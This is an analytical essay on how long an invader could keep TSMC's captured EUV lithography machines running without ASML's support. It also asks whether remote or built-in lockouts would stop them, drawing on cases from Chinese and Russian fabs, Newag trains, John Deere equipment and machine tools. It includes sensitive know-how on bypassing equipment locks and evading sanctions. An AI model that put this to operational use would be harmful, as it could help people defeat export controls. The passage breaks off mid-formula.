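As an illustration, suppose 100 identical machines each need one critical part that lasts 12 months in use. The installed parts are half worn on average, and 20 new spares are in storage. The number of spares is invented, because neither ASML nor TSMC publishes how many it keeps in Taiwan. A machine-month is one machine running for one month.

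100 installed parts × 6 months left = 600 machine-months

20 spares × 12 months = 240 machine-months

Total = 840 machine-months

Spread over all 100 machines, that is 8.4 months each. If the invader ran only 20 machines, it would be 42 months.

The 8.4 months is an average. The full fleet could not run that long, because some of the installed parts are nearly worn out at the start and a spare can serve only one machine at a time. If the parts' ages are evenly spread, about eight wear out each month, so the 20 spares run out after 2.4 months and the fleet begins to shrink. Fifty machines would still be running after 8.4 months and 20 after a year, and the last would stop after 14.4 months.

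Running 20 machines for 42 months is possible on paper, because each machine can use six parts one after another. But the invader would have to shut down the other 80 machines at the start, before they used up the parts. That means giving up most of the fab's output while the machines still work, and a government eager to show that it had captured a working industry might be slow to do so.

This calculation omits several factors, some of which matter less than one might expect. For example, engineers may ruin some parts while installing them. Running 20 machines for 42 months takes 100 replacements. If one in ten replacements ruined the new part, the fleet would last about 38 months. Even if half did, it would last 24 months.

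A second scarce part would matter more. Suppose it lasts only six months, the installed ones are half worn, and there are ten spares. That gives 120 machine-months, or six months for 20 machines, however many of the first part remain. The fleet lasts only as long as the supply of whichever part runs out first, and an EUV machine has many parts that could run out first. Several could also fail together, since a fault in the tin supply can contaminate the collector and the chamber around it.

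If recalibrating a machine after each replacement took a month of measuring and adjusting, the 20 machines would produce less, but most parts would not wear while the machines stood idle. Seals, electronics and anything else that ages without use would still deteriorate. If nobody could recalibrate a machine after fitting a certain part, spares of that part from the donor machines would be useless.

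The machines also differ. According to Maas and colleagues, the NXE:3800E has a more powerful laser, a higher droplet rate, a new tin management system and faster wafer stages than the NXE:3600D. Many of its parts would probably not fit the older model. A hundred machines from three incompatible generations would form three smaller pools of spare parts, and the rarest model might not be worth keeping in service.

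The calculation leaves out one advantage of donor machines. Eighty idle machines contain 80 sets of circuit boards, sensors and mirrors that hardly wear but occasionally fail. Those are the parts a normal storeroom is least likely to hold in quantity.

A fleet of 20 machines would probably still make enough chips for military needs, even with output well below normal. Chen's figures imply that the average EUV machine exposed about 1,200 wafers a day in the second quarter of 2021. At that rate, 20 machines could make about 36,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV layers each, before any losses from poor yield. The real number would be a good deal lower, because this estimate assumes that the machines ran as well as they did with ASML's help and that the rest of the fab kept pace.

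### A plausible range

It is reasonable to say that full commercial production would end "quickly", but a patient owner of many machines could keep some of them printing for much longer. The estimates below are rough because they combine the wear figures with the illustrative calculations.

| What the invader has | Plausible time before it stops printing usable chips |
|---|---|
| One machine, no experienced staff | Days to a few weeks |
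| One machine, experienced staff and a normal stock of spares | Two to eight months |
| A hundred machines at full speed | Full output for one to three months, and half the machines idle after four to nine |
| Twenty machines with parts from eighty others | One to three years, with declining yield |

The shortest estimates depend mostly on staff. A machine that needs attention about once a week won't run for long if the people maintaining it have never serviced one, even if they have plenty of spare parts. The longest estimates depend on the stock of the scarcest part and the fab's ability to recalibrate a machine after that part is fitted. If TSMC's engineers already do that work for the source, stages and sensors, a small fleet could plausibly last three years. If they depend on ASML for any part that fails about once a year, even a fleet using parts stripped from other machines would struggle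 to get far into its second year.

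## Chipmaking machines that lost their makers' support

As far as is publicly known, no fab has had to run EUV machines without ASML's help, so estimates of how long they would last are untested. But since 2018, several chipmakers in China and Russia have lost their suppliers' help with simpler machines. One ran short of materials within months, while others appear to have kept going for about two years.

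### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company with a new $6 billion plant on China's south-eastern coast, where it planned to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. In late October 2018 the US government banned exports to it and accused it of stealing American technology. Staff from Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, left on the day of the ban, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Two other American suppliers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, recalled their engineers too. Although ASML is Dutch, its staff also left within days, abandoning their work on a second production line.

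ASML's departure from Jinhua is good evidence that the company can withdraw support very quickly when the US government wants it to. But Jinhua was only a small new customer, and ASML might hesitate longer over TSMC.

Jinhua had a pilot line that made 5,000 usable wafers a month, a twelfth of what it planned for the full plant. In November its managers still intended to continue production, and the Chinese equipment maker NAURA was still delivering machines. But Jinhua also depended on a Taiwanese partner, UMC, for its chip technology, and UMC stopped work on the project two days after the ban. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent went home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. The article also cited a Financial Times report that production would halt by March 2019 because imported materials were running out.

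The line therefore seems to have run for up to five months without its suppliers' engineers, and it was about to stop because of a lack of materials, not a broken machine. The machines might have kept working much longer. A captured fab in Taiwan could also run short of materials, since TSMC's former chairman Mark Liu named materials and chemicals first when he listed what its fabs need from abroad. Its staff would be far more capable, however. Jinhua was less than three years old and still training many of its workers, whereas TSMC has serviced EUV machines jointly with ASML for years.

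### YMTC after October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also limited how Americans could support production at certain Chinese fabs without a licence, according to S&P Global. Yangtze Memory Technologies Co. (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, was among the first companies affected. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing their employees from YMTC within about a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Suppliers stopped supporting machines they had already installed and suspended new installations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. Evertiq reported that American employees of YMTC and other Chinese chip companies were also resigning.

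Nobody outside YMTC knew whether its engineers could repair the machines themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that the company would sooner or later have to cut or even end production if they could not.

YMTC was still producing chips almost two years later. By September 2024 it had moved much of its work to machines from the Chinese makers AMEC, Naura and Piotech, according to TechNode (2024). Its newer flash chips, with 232 layers of memory cells, competed with those of Samsung and Micron. The company still relied on important machines from ASML and Lam.

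Part of the explanation is that YMTC found other sources of spare parts. Pan reported in *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier* that the company was working with Chinese equipment makers to copy parts for its Lam machines. One was the electrostatic chuck, which holds a wafer by electrical attraction and wears out in normal use. A person familiar with the effort called it a matter of life or death for YMTC, which had recently received US$7 billion from state-backed investors. YMTC's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, suggested that suppliers who could no longer keep their machines running should buy them back.

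YMTC's survival suggests that a fab won't necessarily stop soon after losing its suppliers' support, but it is weaker evidence about EUV machines. Lam's machines etch wafers and deposit films on them. Chinese companies already made machines of the same general kind, so they knew a good deal about the parts before anyone asked them to copy one. No Chinese company has that sort of experience with EUV machines. Lam may also have resumed some service before September 2024, so YMTC did not necessarily manage without Lam for the whole two years.

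YMTC did not lose ASML's support either. Tom's Hardware had expected the American rules to keep ASML's employees away too, but Dutch law allowed the company to service machines in China, and it was still doing so in 2026. The case is therefore rather poor evidence about lithography machines, though it is good evidence about etching machines.

TechSpot wrote that SMIC had reportedly upgraded older ASML DUV lithography machines with refurbished modules and performance data from secondary markets. The upgrades made the machines last longer and slightly improved yields. Unlike an isolated fab, SMIC could presumably still call ASML if something went wrong.

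### Old ASML machines in Russia

Russian fabs have had to run lithography machines without ASML's support since the European Union tightened its sanctions in 2022. Using Russian customs records, the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in September 2024 that Russian firms were buying spare parts for ASML's PAS 5500, a 1990s model. Small importers had brought in parts at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Trouw found at least one late-1990s ASML machine in Russia. It concluded that chips recovered from drones shot down over Ukraine had most likely come from an ASML machine, according to Dutch News' *Russians have Dutch chip making machine for weapons* (2024).

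*Russian firms bought spare parts for 25-year-old ASML machines, says newspaper Trouw* (Sterling, 2024) reports that the buyers used Chinese middlemen whom Trouw could not trace. ASML replied that it had sent nothing to Russia in recent years and had sold few machines there even before the sanctions. Reuters could not verify the customs records.

If they are right, the Russians imported parts seven or eight times a month for nearly two years. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because one import might be a crate of lenses or a single seal, and the number of machines the parts were for is not public.

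Two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government about the report. Ministers replied on 18 October in *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (2024) ("Questions from the members Van der Burg and Kamminga"), published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. They could not confirm the number or contents of the shipments, though they recognised the general picture of strategic goods reaching Russia despite sanctions. They declined to say how many ASML machines Russia has, because a company's past exports are confidential. They also believed that Russia's arms industry still depended almost entirely on imported Western components, partly because weapons makers usually certify a design with particular chips, which are hard to copy exactly. So even if the old machines still work, they have not made Russia self-sufficient.

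The PAS 5500 is about the easiest ASML machine to keep running without ASML's support. It prints with light of 365 or 193 nanometres, so it has no tin plasma that would dirty its optics. ASML plans to support the model until 2035, and spare parts are plentiful, particularly in China, according to EMSNow's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*. EUV machines have no comparable second-hand market, and ASML counts only 26 as retired. An invader that seized a fab in Taiwan would probably find most of its second-hand EUV parts there and in nearby fabs.

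### Servicing DUV machines in China without ASML

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, has said that Chinese fabs could keep their DUV machines running without his company. In November 2026, while the MATCH Act was still before Congress, he appeared with Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, at an event held by the news outlet Semafor. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Fouquet said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, somebody else would immediately start servicing the machines under another brand. He added that other makers had already stopped servicing their machines, and that the fabs that owned them were still running. He presumably meant the American suppliers.

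Fouquet had a strong reason to say this. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. A servicing ban is easier to argue against if it would not stop the machines. Five months earlier, while denying that an EUV machine had reached China, ASML argued that EUV machines depend on its constant servicing. Both claims suited the company at the time, but both could be true because DUV machines are much simpler.

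Fouquet's remark is some evidence that DUV machines have no automatic lockout, because another company could not simply take over servicing machines that locked themselves after losing contact with ASML. The remark has no bearing on whether ASML can send DUV machines a stop command, and ASML may have designed its EUV machines differently.

The accounts of Jinhua, YMTC and the Russian fabs do not mention a maker locking a machine remotely either. That is weak evidence, because nobody had asked the suppliers in China to do more than leave. In Russia, the models from the 1990s are older than ASML's data connection, and a machine that a trader resold might never have been connected to it.

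Little is publicly known about who would maintain these machines. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) ("ASML's CEO pours cold water in public") says that Chinese fabs are speeding up efforts to build their own maintenance system, though this Chinese report on Fouquet's remarks is a less reliable source. Some of the parts they would need are easy to get. In November 2025, ASML told the Dutch broadcaster NOS (2025) that a list of its shipments to China consisted of older, generic parts and materials that needed no export licence.

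Chinese engineers reportedly took apart a DUV machine, could not get it working again and had to ask ASML for help. The Dutch engineers who came soon realised what had happened, according to TechSpot. The story is plausible but unconfirmed. Taking a machine apart to learn how it was made is also riskier than replacing a worn part.

ASML's main argument against a servicing ban is that it would speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Once fabs had learned to maintain the machines themselves, they would keep that ability even if Washington later lifted the ban. ASML would also no longer know what the machines were doing. In an earlier version of the argument, reported by TrendForce, Fouquet said ASML wanted to keep servicing its machines in China partly so that Chinese companies would not maintain them independently and leak sensitive information.

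The argument is convincing about repairs, because fabs with billions of dollars' worth of DUV machines would not let them stand idle, and YMTC has already found local suppliers for some of its American machines. It is less convincing about new machines, because China has been trying to replace ASML for years without a servicing ban to motivate it.

Chinese manufacturers are also far from making enough machines to fill the gap. China began limited production of its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, in the summer of 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The state-owned maker planned to build five that year and 20 the next, according to Financial News (2026), while ASML supplied 131 in 2025. A servicing ban might therefore reduce Chinese fabs' output considerably before it led to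 many substitutes.

Another Chinese DUV machine, which SMIC and Huawei are testing, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses may well have come out of ASML machines. If so, Chinese engineers have tried to make one machine's optics work in another of a different design. That is harder than moving a part between two identical machines, as a captured fab would have to do. It is too early to tell how well this has worked.

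People who had learned to repair DUV machines without ASML's help would be obvious candidates to send to Taiwan. They would understand ASML's stages, sensors and software, which are probably similar in DUV and EUV machines, but they would know nothing about EUV's tin droplets or mirrors in a vacuum unless they had worked on China's own EUV project.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In early 2025 a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which cited two people with knowledge of the project. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Some were Chinese-born and recently retired, and at least some worked under false names. The team took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through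 intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used restricted parts from Japan's Nikon and Canon.

The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and is many times larger than ASML's. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* dismissed it as an assembly of mismatched parts that was unfit for any manufacturing.

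That may be right, but building an EUV machine is much harder than maintaining one that ASML has already built and calibrated, so the fact that the team had not printed a chip is weak evidence that it could not maintain a captured machine. The team has struggled most to obtain mirrors as good as Zeiss's, which a captured machine would already contain.

The light source wears faster than any other part of an EUV machine, and the team has at least got one working. China has also recruited Lin Nan, who used to lead light source technology at ASML. His group at a Shanghai research institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

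In another part of the project, which is even closer to repair work, about 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Those who succeed get a bonus. The work is partly meant to copy the components, but it also trains the graduates to handle them. They cannot learn from it how to keep a whole machine within a nanometre or two of its target for months, and nobody on the project is known to have done that except at ASML or its customers.

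The prototype does not appear to have made a chip since. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) ("Huawei confirms the development of Chinese EUV lithography"). That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. The source produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production, according to Li's *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (2026). It is unclear whether the company has any connection to the Shenzhen laboratory.

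ASML's light source has reached 600 watts, 40 times as much as the Chinese source. Even if someone fitted the Chinese source to a captured machine, it would give enough light for only a handful of wafers an hour. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thought China's announcements might partly be meant to persuade the United States that its export restrictions were pointless.

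China therefore has people who know a lot about EUV light sources and some who have worked at ASML, but it does not yet have replacements for the parts an isolated fab would run out of.

### Whether possession brings the skill to maintain a machine

Gilli and colleagues argue that having an EUV machine does not give its owner the skill to maintain it. Their first reason is that the machine's parts affect one another. Heat from the laser and vibration from the moving mask can each push other parts out of tolerance. Engineers have learned to manage these effects through decades of tests and failures. Much of what they know is not written down, and no single person knows all of it.

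Their best example is an engineer who felt a barely noticeable distortion in a cooling hose, which no manual teaches anyone to detect. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped at once.

About 10,000 ASML support engineers work in customers' fabs, in twelve-hour shifts day and night. They train for nearly a year at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before working on a machine unsupervised.

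They also point out that an EUV machine cannot make a chip by itself. A few companies, most of them Japanese, make nearly all the photoresist. Tokyo Electron makes practically all the machines that apply and develop it for EUV, and two or three companies make the blank plates for masks. Suppliers spend years matching these materials to the machine. A poorly matched photoresist may give off molecules that contaminate the mirrors, so a fab cannot safely try any photoresist it can find.

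Gilli and colleagues were considering a smuggled machine that arrives in China without the people or equipment that had surrounded it. The strongest reply is that an invader of Taiwan might also control the skilled people. TSMC's machines would already be installed and calibrated, with the right equipment around them and the engineers who had recently serviced them nearby. One of ASML's three training centres would also be on the island.

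A year of training is also short compared with the one to three years that 20 machines might run on parts from 80 others. If enough experienced engineers stayed, they could train replacements for those who left. Building an EUV machine is much harder than keeping one running, but Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China's effort to develop EUV was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline", partly because a commercial machine now exists to learn from.

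Gilli and colleagues also use a high standard, which requires reproducing and running the technology at competitive performance and scale. A government making chips for its own use would not have to meet that standard, and YMTC survived even though it had to compete with Samsung.

The reply depends heavily on engineers being willing to help. Soldiers could force them to come to work, but could hardly make them notice or report a warped hose. It also leaves out materials. Skilled staff could replace a collector mirror with one from a donor machine, but they could not make EUV photoresist. Middlemen might obtain some, as they apparently obtained parts for Russia, but few companies make it and they would be watching for unusual orders. A captured fab with good engineers could end up where Jinhua was heading in early 2019, with working machines but too little material to run through them.

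## Machines in other industries that were locked from a distance

There is no public record of anyone remotely disabling an EUV machine, but a tractor dealer in Ukraine reportedly disabled looted machinery this way. Software in Polish trains stopped them from running after rival workshops had serviced them, and makers of precision machine tools openly sell machines that stop working when somebody moves them. A Norwegian transport operator has also tested whether a Chinese manufacturer could stop its buses. These cases give some idea of how long a lock can keep an unauthorized user from running a machine.

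### Looted tractors in Chechnya

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a dealership that sold John Deere farm machinery. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, said the troops shipped equipment more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not use it because it had been locked remotely. DW put the loss at 27 vehicles worth nearly $5 million. The trade magazine Farm Equipment identified the dealer as Agrotek and wrote that Agrotek itself had disabled the machines. The dealer presumably still owned this stock, so the case resembles TSMC switching off its own machines more than ASML switching off a customer's.

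The lock apparently needed a live connection. GPS data placed the machines in the village of Zakhan Yurt, so the thieves had not disconnected them. The reports do not give the date of the command or explain what it did inside the machine. If Agrotek sent it before the machines left Melitopol, the lock lasted the whole journey, but if Agrotek sent it later, it worked only because the machines were still connected. Soldiers stealing tractors may not think to disconnect them, but an army that had planned to seize TSMC's fabs would surely think to disconnect the EUV machines.

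All these reports come from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman who spoke to CNN. The Washington Times (2022) repeated that the machines were useless at a farm near Grozny. No public account appears to cover what happened to them after May 2022, so the lock may have held for years or only a few weeks.

### Newag's trains

The best-documented lock that worked without a connection was in trains made by the Polish company Newag. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) summarises a conference talk by the researchers who found it. A regional operator, Lower Silesian Railways, had eleven Newag trains that needed an overhaul after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, SPS, underbid Newag by about $750,000 and won the job. In spring 2022 it finished reassembling the first train, following Newag's 20,000-page manual. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but the motors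 got no power. The second train had the same problem. Newag would not help, and blamed a "safety system" that the manual did not mention.

SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, three of whom took on the work. They had no documentation for the on-board computer. They copied the software from working and non-working trains, compared the copies, and found stored values that differed. It took them a little under two months to start the first train. By then they had ruined one spare computer and burnt out another, which they repaired with parts from the first.

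The researchers needed months more to find out why the trains had stopped. One version of the software contained the coordinates of several workshops, most of them belonging to companies other than Newag, and disabled a train that had spent at least ten days at one of them. On other trains, the researchers found locks that took effect when someone replaced a component with one that had a different serial number, or when the train had travelled a million kilometres. None of these locks needed a message from Newag, because the train had its own clock, mileage counter and satellite receiver. One train also had a device with a mobile modem, and the on-board computer sent the state of the lock to it. When the researchers removed the device, everything still worked.

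Newag denied locking the trains and demanded that operators take the repaired ones out of service, claiming that hackers had made them unsafe, according to 404 Media. It also sued SPS and the researchers for almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million). But according to *Newag admits* (rysiek, 2024), the company acknowledged in that case that the defendants had not modified its software. SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors had taken up the matter, Krechetov and Savenkova reported.

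The researchers were working for a company that stood to lose its contract, so they had an interest in blaming Newag. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a train's software to contain the coordinates of competitors' workshops. The researchers examined 29 trains and found functions missing from the official instructions in 24 of them. The trains also ran once the researchers had removed the locks, which is strong evidence that the locks had stopped them.

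A manufacturer's software can therefore contain a lock for years without the owner noticing. That makes it a little more plausible that ASML could hide one from TSMC, though TSMC has far more expertise and better access to its machines than a regional railway has.

But the researchers were able to undo Newag's lock. Whoever wrote it seems to have wanted it to look like a breakdown, and had not protected it well against anyone who examined the software. Staff could even release one version by pressing the right buttons in the cab, until a software update removed that option. Almost all the difficulty was in unlocking the first train. Once the researchers understood the locks, they built a tool that released other trains across Poland.

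The locks were also unreliable. On 21 November 2022 a train's computer reported a broken compressor, but mechanics found nothing wrong with it. The software was written to report this fault if the day was 21 or later, the month was November or later, and the year was 2021 or later. The train's service had been due in November 2021, but it went into the workshop early and did not return to the tracks until January. The lock therefore took effect a year late, on a train that nobody was servicing. The date would have stopped meeting these conditions on 1 December.

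The risk of a similar mistake gives ASML a reason to avoid timed locks in EUV machines, or at least to test them much more carefully than this one was tested.

### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

Ruter runs public transport in and around Oslo. In 2025 it tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong alongside a three-year-old one from VDL, a Dutch company. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers drove the buses in underground mines to block outside signals. ScandAsia explains that VDL's bus can receive software updates only through a physical connection, while Yutong's receives them over a mobile network.

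In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the operator Ruter says that Yutong can use a Romanian SIM card to access the system controlling the battery and power supply, and could therefore "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Ruter does not report finding a stop command or halting a bus with one. It inferred the ability from the access. Taiwan's technology minister made a similar inference about chipmaking machines, but Ruter's engineers had at least examined the bus.

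Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, the driver's display and diagnostics but not the control of the vehicle. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. Yutong may have meant that it doesn't send dangerous updates, even if the connection allows them. The same distinction between practice and capability applies to the "authorized commands" that ASML can send to its machines.

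The bus was easy to disconnect. According to Bus-News, all its critical functions share one outside connection, so removing the SIM card cuts them off immediately and leaves Ruter in control. Ruter is also installing a system that delays incoming signals so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. They could spot an update that switches off the battery much more easily than TSMC could find a few hostile lines among ASML's millions of lines of code.

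If Fortune's description is right, the buses also kept running underground without a signal. That would rule out a lock that takes effect as soon as the connection fails, but not one that takes effect only after weeks without a connection.

### Machine tools that lock when moved

Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. They can make parts for missiles and nuclear weapons as well as for cars, so governments restrict their export. A maker can check its first customer but has little control over a later sale. Several makers have therefore fitted their machines with sensors that detect when they are moved. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom did so in 2001 for some of its exports, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*. Mazak, a Japanese company, followed. After a Mazak machine is moved, it will not run until the company supplies a unique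 code, according to American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*.

Unlike Newag, these makers tell their customers about the lock. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) reproduces a warning plaque stating that the machine will stop working after excessive vibration or relocation. It advises owners to consult the supplier before any move, even one requested by their own government.

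The German-Japanese company DMG Mori has a stricter procedure. Its *Export Control* says that all the company's machines carry a device that detects relocation using GPS. To activate a machine, export control staff first register where it is going and which employee will visit. That employee then takes a second GPS reading on site, and the machine stays locked if the two readings do not match. An owner who had moved a machine illegally would therefore have to deceive the employee on site.

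Kamil Galeev, whose group Rhodus studies Russian missile production, told IStories that many machine-tool makers can see their machines in real time and often withhold an activation key until the buyer has installed the machine and contacted them. IStories' *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024) found that Russia still imported at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth of machine tools and components in 2023, including 295 million roubles' worth from DMG Mori. *Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026) found at least 48 shipments from Türkiye to Russia of machine tools made at DMG Mori's Polish factory.

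Customs records do not show whether a machine worked when it arrived. Some machines may have had no lock. DMG Mori's web page says all its machines have one, but in August 2024 the company said it was still "expanding the installation" of these devices (DMG Mori, 2024), so older machines probably lacked them. It also said it could not rule out illegal deliveries by third parties. Russian factories kept buying foreign machine tools, which they would probably not have done if most had arrived locked and stayed locked. Militarnyi's *Blood on the Blueprints* reports that Russian buyers disable the trackers and break the access codes. The report gives no success rate and comes from a Ukrainian military news site, but it is consistent with the continued purchases.

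Russia is also trying to do without the makers' software altogether. Companies in Almaz-Antey, a state-owned producer of air defence systems, are developing spare parts for Western machine tools and plan to replace their control systems, according to ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders*. In May 2026, four years into the war, a factory that the Russian state had taken from DMG Mori exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models, at least one with Russian controls. Russian customers still preferred control systems from the Japanese company Fanuc, partly because more people knew how to use them.

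An EUV machine would be far harder to convert than a machine tool. A machine tool's controls mainly guide a cutter along a programmed path, and several companies sell systems that can do this. Only ASML sells software that can run an EUV machine.

The Russian experience also suggests that makers may hesitate to use whatever remote access they have. In April 2024, Galeev described an attack on the software of Russia's machine tools as a future possibility. Two years later, ZN.UA was still urging Siemens and Fanuc to act. The makers may have lacked a suitable command, the factories may have taken their machines offline, or the makers may have feared lawsuits and losing other customers' trust. ASML would have to weigh the same risks, though the capture of TSMC's fabs would be a much clearer emergency than the resale of a machine tool.

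### Triggers that work without a connection

The table compares the four cases.

| Machine | What sets off the lock | Does it need a live connection? | What it takes to get the machine running again |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Deere farm machinery | A command, reportedly from the dealer | Yes, when the command arrives | Not publicly known |
| Newag trains | Ten days at certain workshops, a replaced part, mileage or a date | No | Nearly two months for the first train, then a reusable tool |
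| Yutong bus | In theory, a command or an update | Yes | Unknown, because Ruter did not report stopping the bus |
| Machine tools | Strong vibration or a change of location | Probably not | A code or visit from the maker, or a way round the lock that takes an unknown amount of time |

Locks like Newag's could work just as well in a captured, air-gapped EUV machine, because the machine's computers certainly track the time and how many wafers it has processed.

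A lock triggered by movement would help against smugglers but not against an invading army, which would probably leave an EUV machine in place because the machine needs the rest of the fab. Such a lock might also cause ASML trouble in peacetime, because Taiwan has frequent earthquakes and a sensor that stopped machines after strong vibration could shut down a whole fab by mistake. ASML apparently did not mention a relocation lock when it told US officials in 2026 that customers could not move an EUV machine without its help, though such a lock would have been its best argument.

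A lock triggered by replaced parts could do more damage, because an invader with a hundred EUV machines would want to strip some of them for parts. In the earlier illustration, with one critical part and 20 spares, 20 machines could run for 42 months. Suppose each machine accepted only the part already installed. The spares would be useless, but the invader could run the machines in turn, starting another whenever one wore out:

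100 machines × 6 months ÷ 20 running at a time = 30 months

So with one critical part, the invader would lose about a quarter of the time to the lock. With many such parts, the loss would be much greater, because each machine would stop for good as soon as one failed, even if the others were nearly new.

There is no public evidence that EUV machines have a lock of this kind. If they did, TSMC's engineers would know about it if they had ever replaced one of the parts themselves, because they would have needed ASML's permission to restart the machine.

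### What an unlocked EUV machine would still need

A tractor or a train is ready for work soon after someone unlocks it. An EUV machine that had stood idle for two months would probably need recalibration before it could print usable chips, and it would still depend on scarce parts. The lock would use up little of the machine's remaining life, because a locked machine makes no tin plasma to wear out its collector mirror while the invader's engineers study the software. But the delay could matter if skilled staff left or chemicals expired in the meantime.

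China could also put far more work into the problem than Dragon Sector did. Dragon Sector had three people working for eight weeks, and a hundred people could do about 33 times as much work in that time. They would not finish 33 times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others, but they could try many approaches at once. A thief has no reason to spend more than $300,000 unlocking a $300,000 harvester, but a hundred EUV machines would be worth over €20 billion, and their strategic value to the Chinese government might be higher still.

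ASML's software is probably much harder to analyse than Newag's. The railway researchers could test an on-board computer on a desk, and they knew they had succeeded when the train moved. If engineers removed a check from an EUV machine's software, the machine might start normally but print each layer slightly out of place. They would then have to work out whether they had damaged the software, the calibration had drifted, or a second lock was still active.

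A false fault report like the one about the train's compressor could do even more harm at an isolated fab. The mechanics in Poland could examine the compressor and see that it was sound, but the fab might use one of its last spares to replace a good part, and the machine would still report the same fault.

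## Whether a shutdown would work during an invasion

Even a well-made lockout would fail in a war if nobody triggered it in time. Someone would have to recognise the attack, decide to act and get an order to people who could carry it out. The command would then have to reach the machines before the connection failed. Once the machines were locked, the invader's engineers could try to undo the lockout.

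### Warning

China would try to leave as little time as possible for a shutdown. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies judges that China plans for a quick win that gives the United States no chance to intervene. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) report that a Chinese analyst with navy connections told them China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one unnamed person's account of a goal, and a real invasion would probably take much longer. China would also find it hard to hide the ships and troops it had gathered for a landing.

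But a government that saw the ships might not know whether an invasion was starting. In October 2024, 153 Chinese aircraft, 17 warships and 14 coastguard vessels surrounded Taiwan for more than twelve hours, according to Baazil and Koc. They were conducting an exercise and left afterward. Stopping the EUV machines during every such exercise would be expensive. At 2,000 euros a minute, the rate used earlier for a lost connection, idling a hundred machines for a day would cost about 288 million euros, not counting spoiled wafers or recalibration.

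China might also avoid an open invasion. Taiwan's latest tabletop exercise, set in 2030, dealt with patrols, blockades and energy shortages instead of a landing, Domino Theory reported. FDD (2025), an American think tank, ran a similar game called Energy Siege. Its participants thought Beijing was more likely to restrict Taiwan's fuel imports than to invade, according to AllMind's summary.

The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which a Chinese blockade cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. A buyer with Chinese state credit then offers to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's air and sea traffic if the deal goes through. This scenario has no obvious moment for shutting down the machines. If TSMC accepted, China would control the fabs as majority shareholder, with their staff still at work.

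### The decision to act

Whoever decides has to weigh a false alarm against a missed attack. Let C be the cost of disabling the machines when no invasion follows, V the value of keeping working machines from an invader, and p the probability that the fabs are about to fall. Acting is worthwhile if

p × V > (1 − p) × C

which means

p > C ÷ (C + V)

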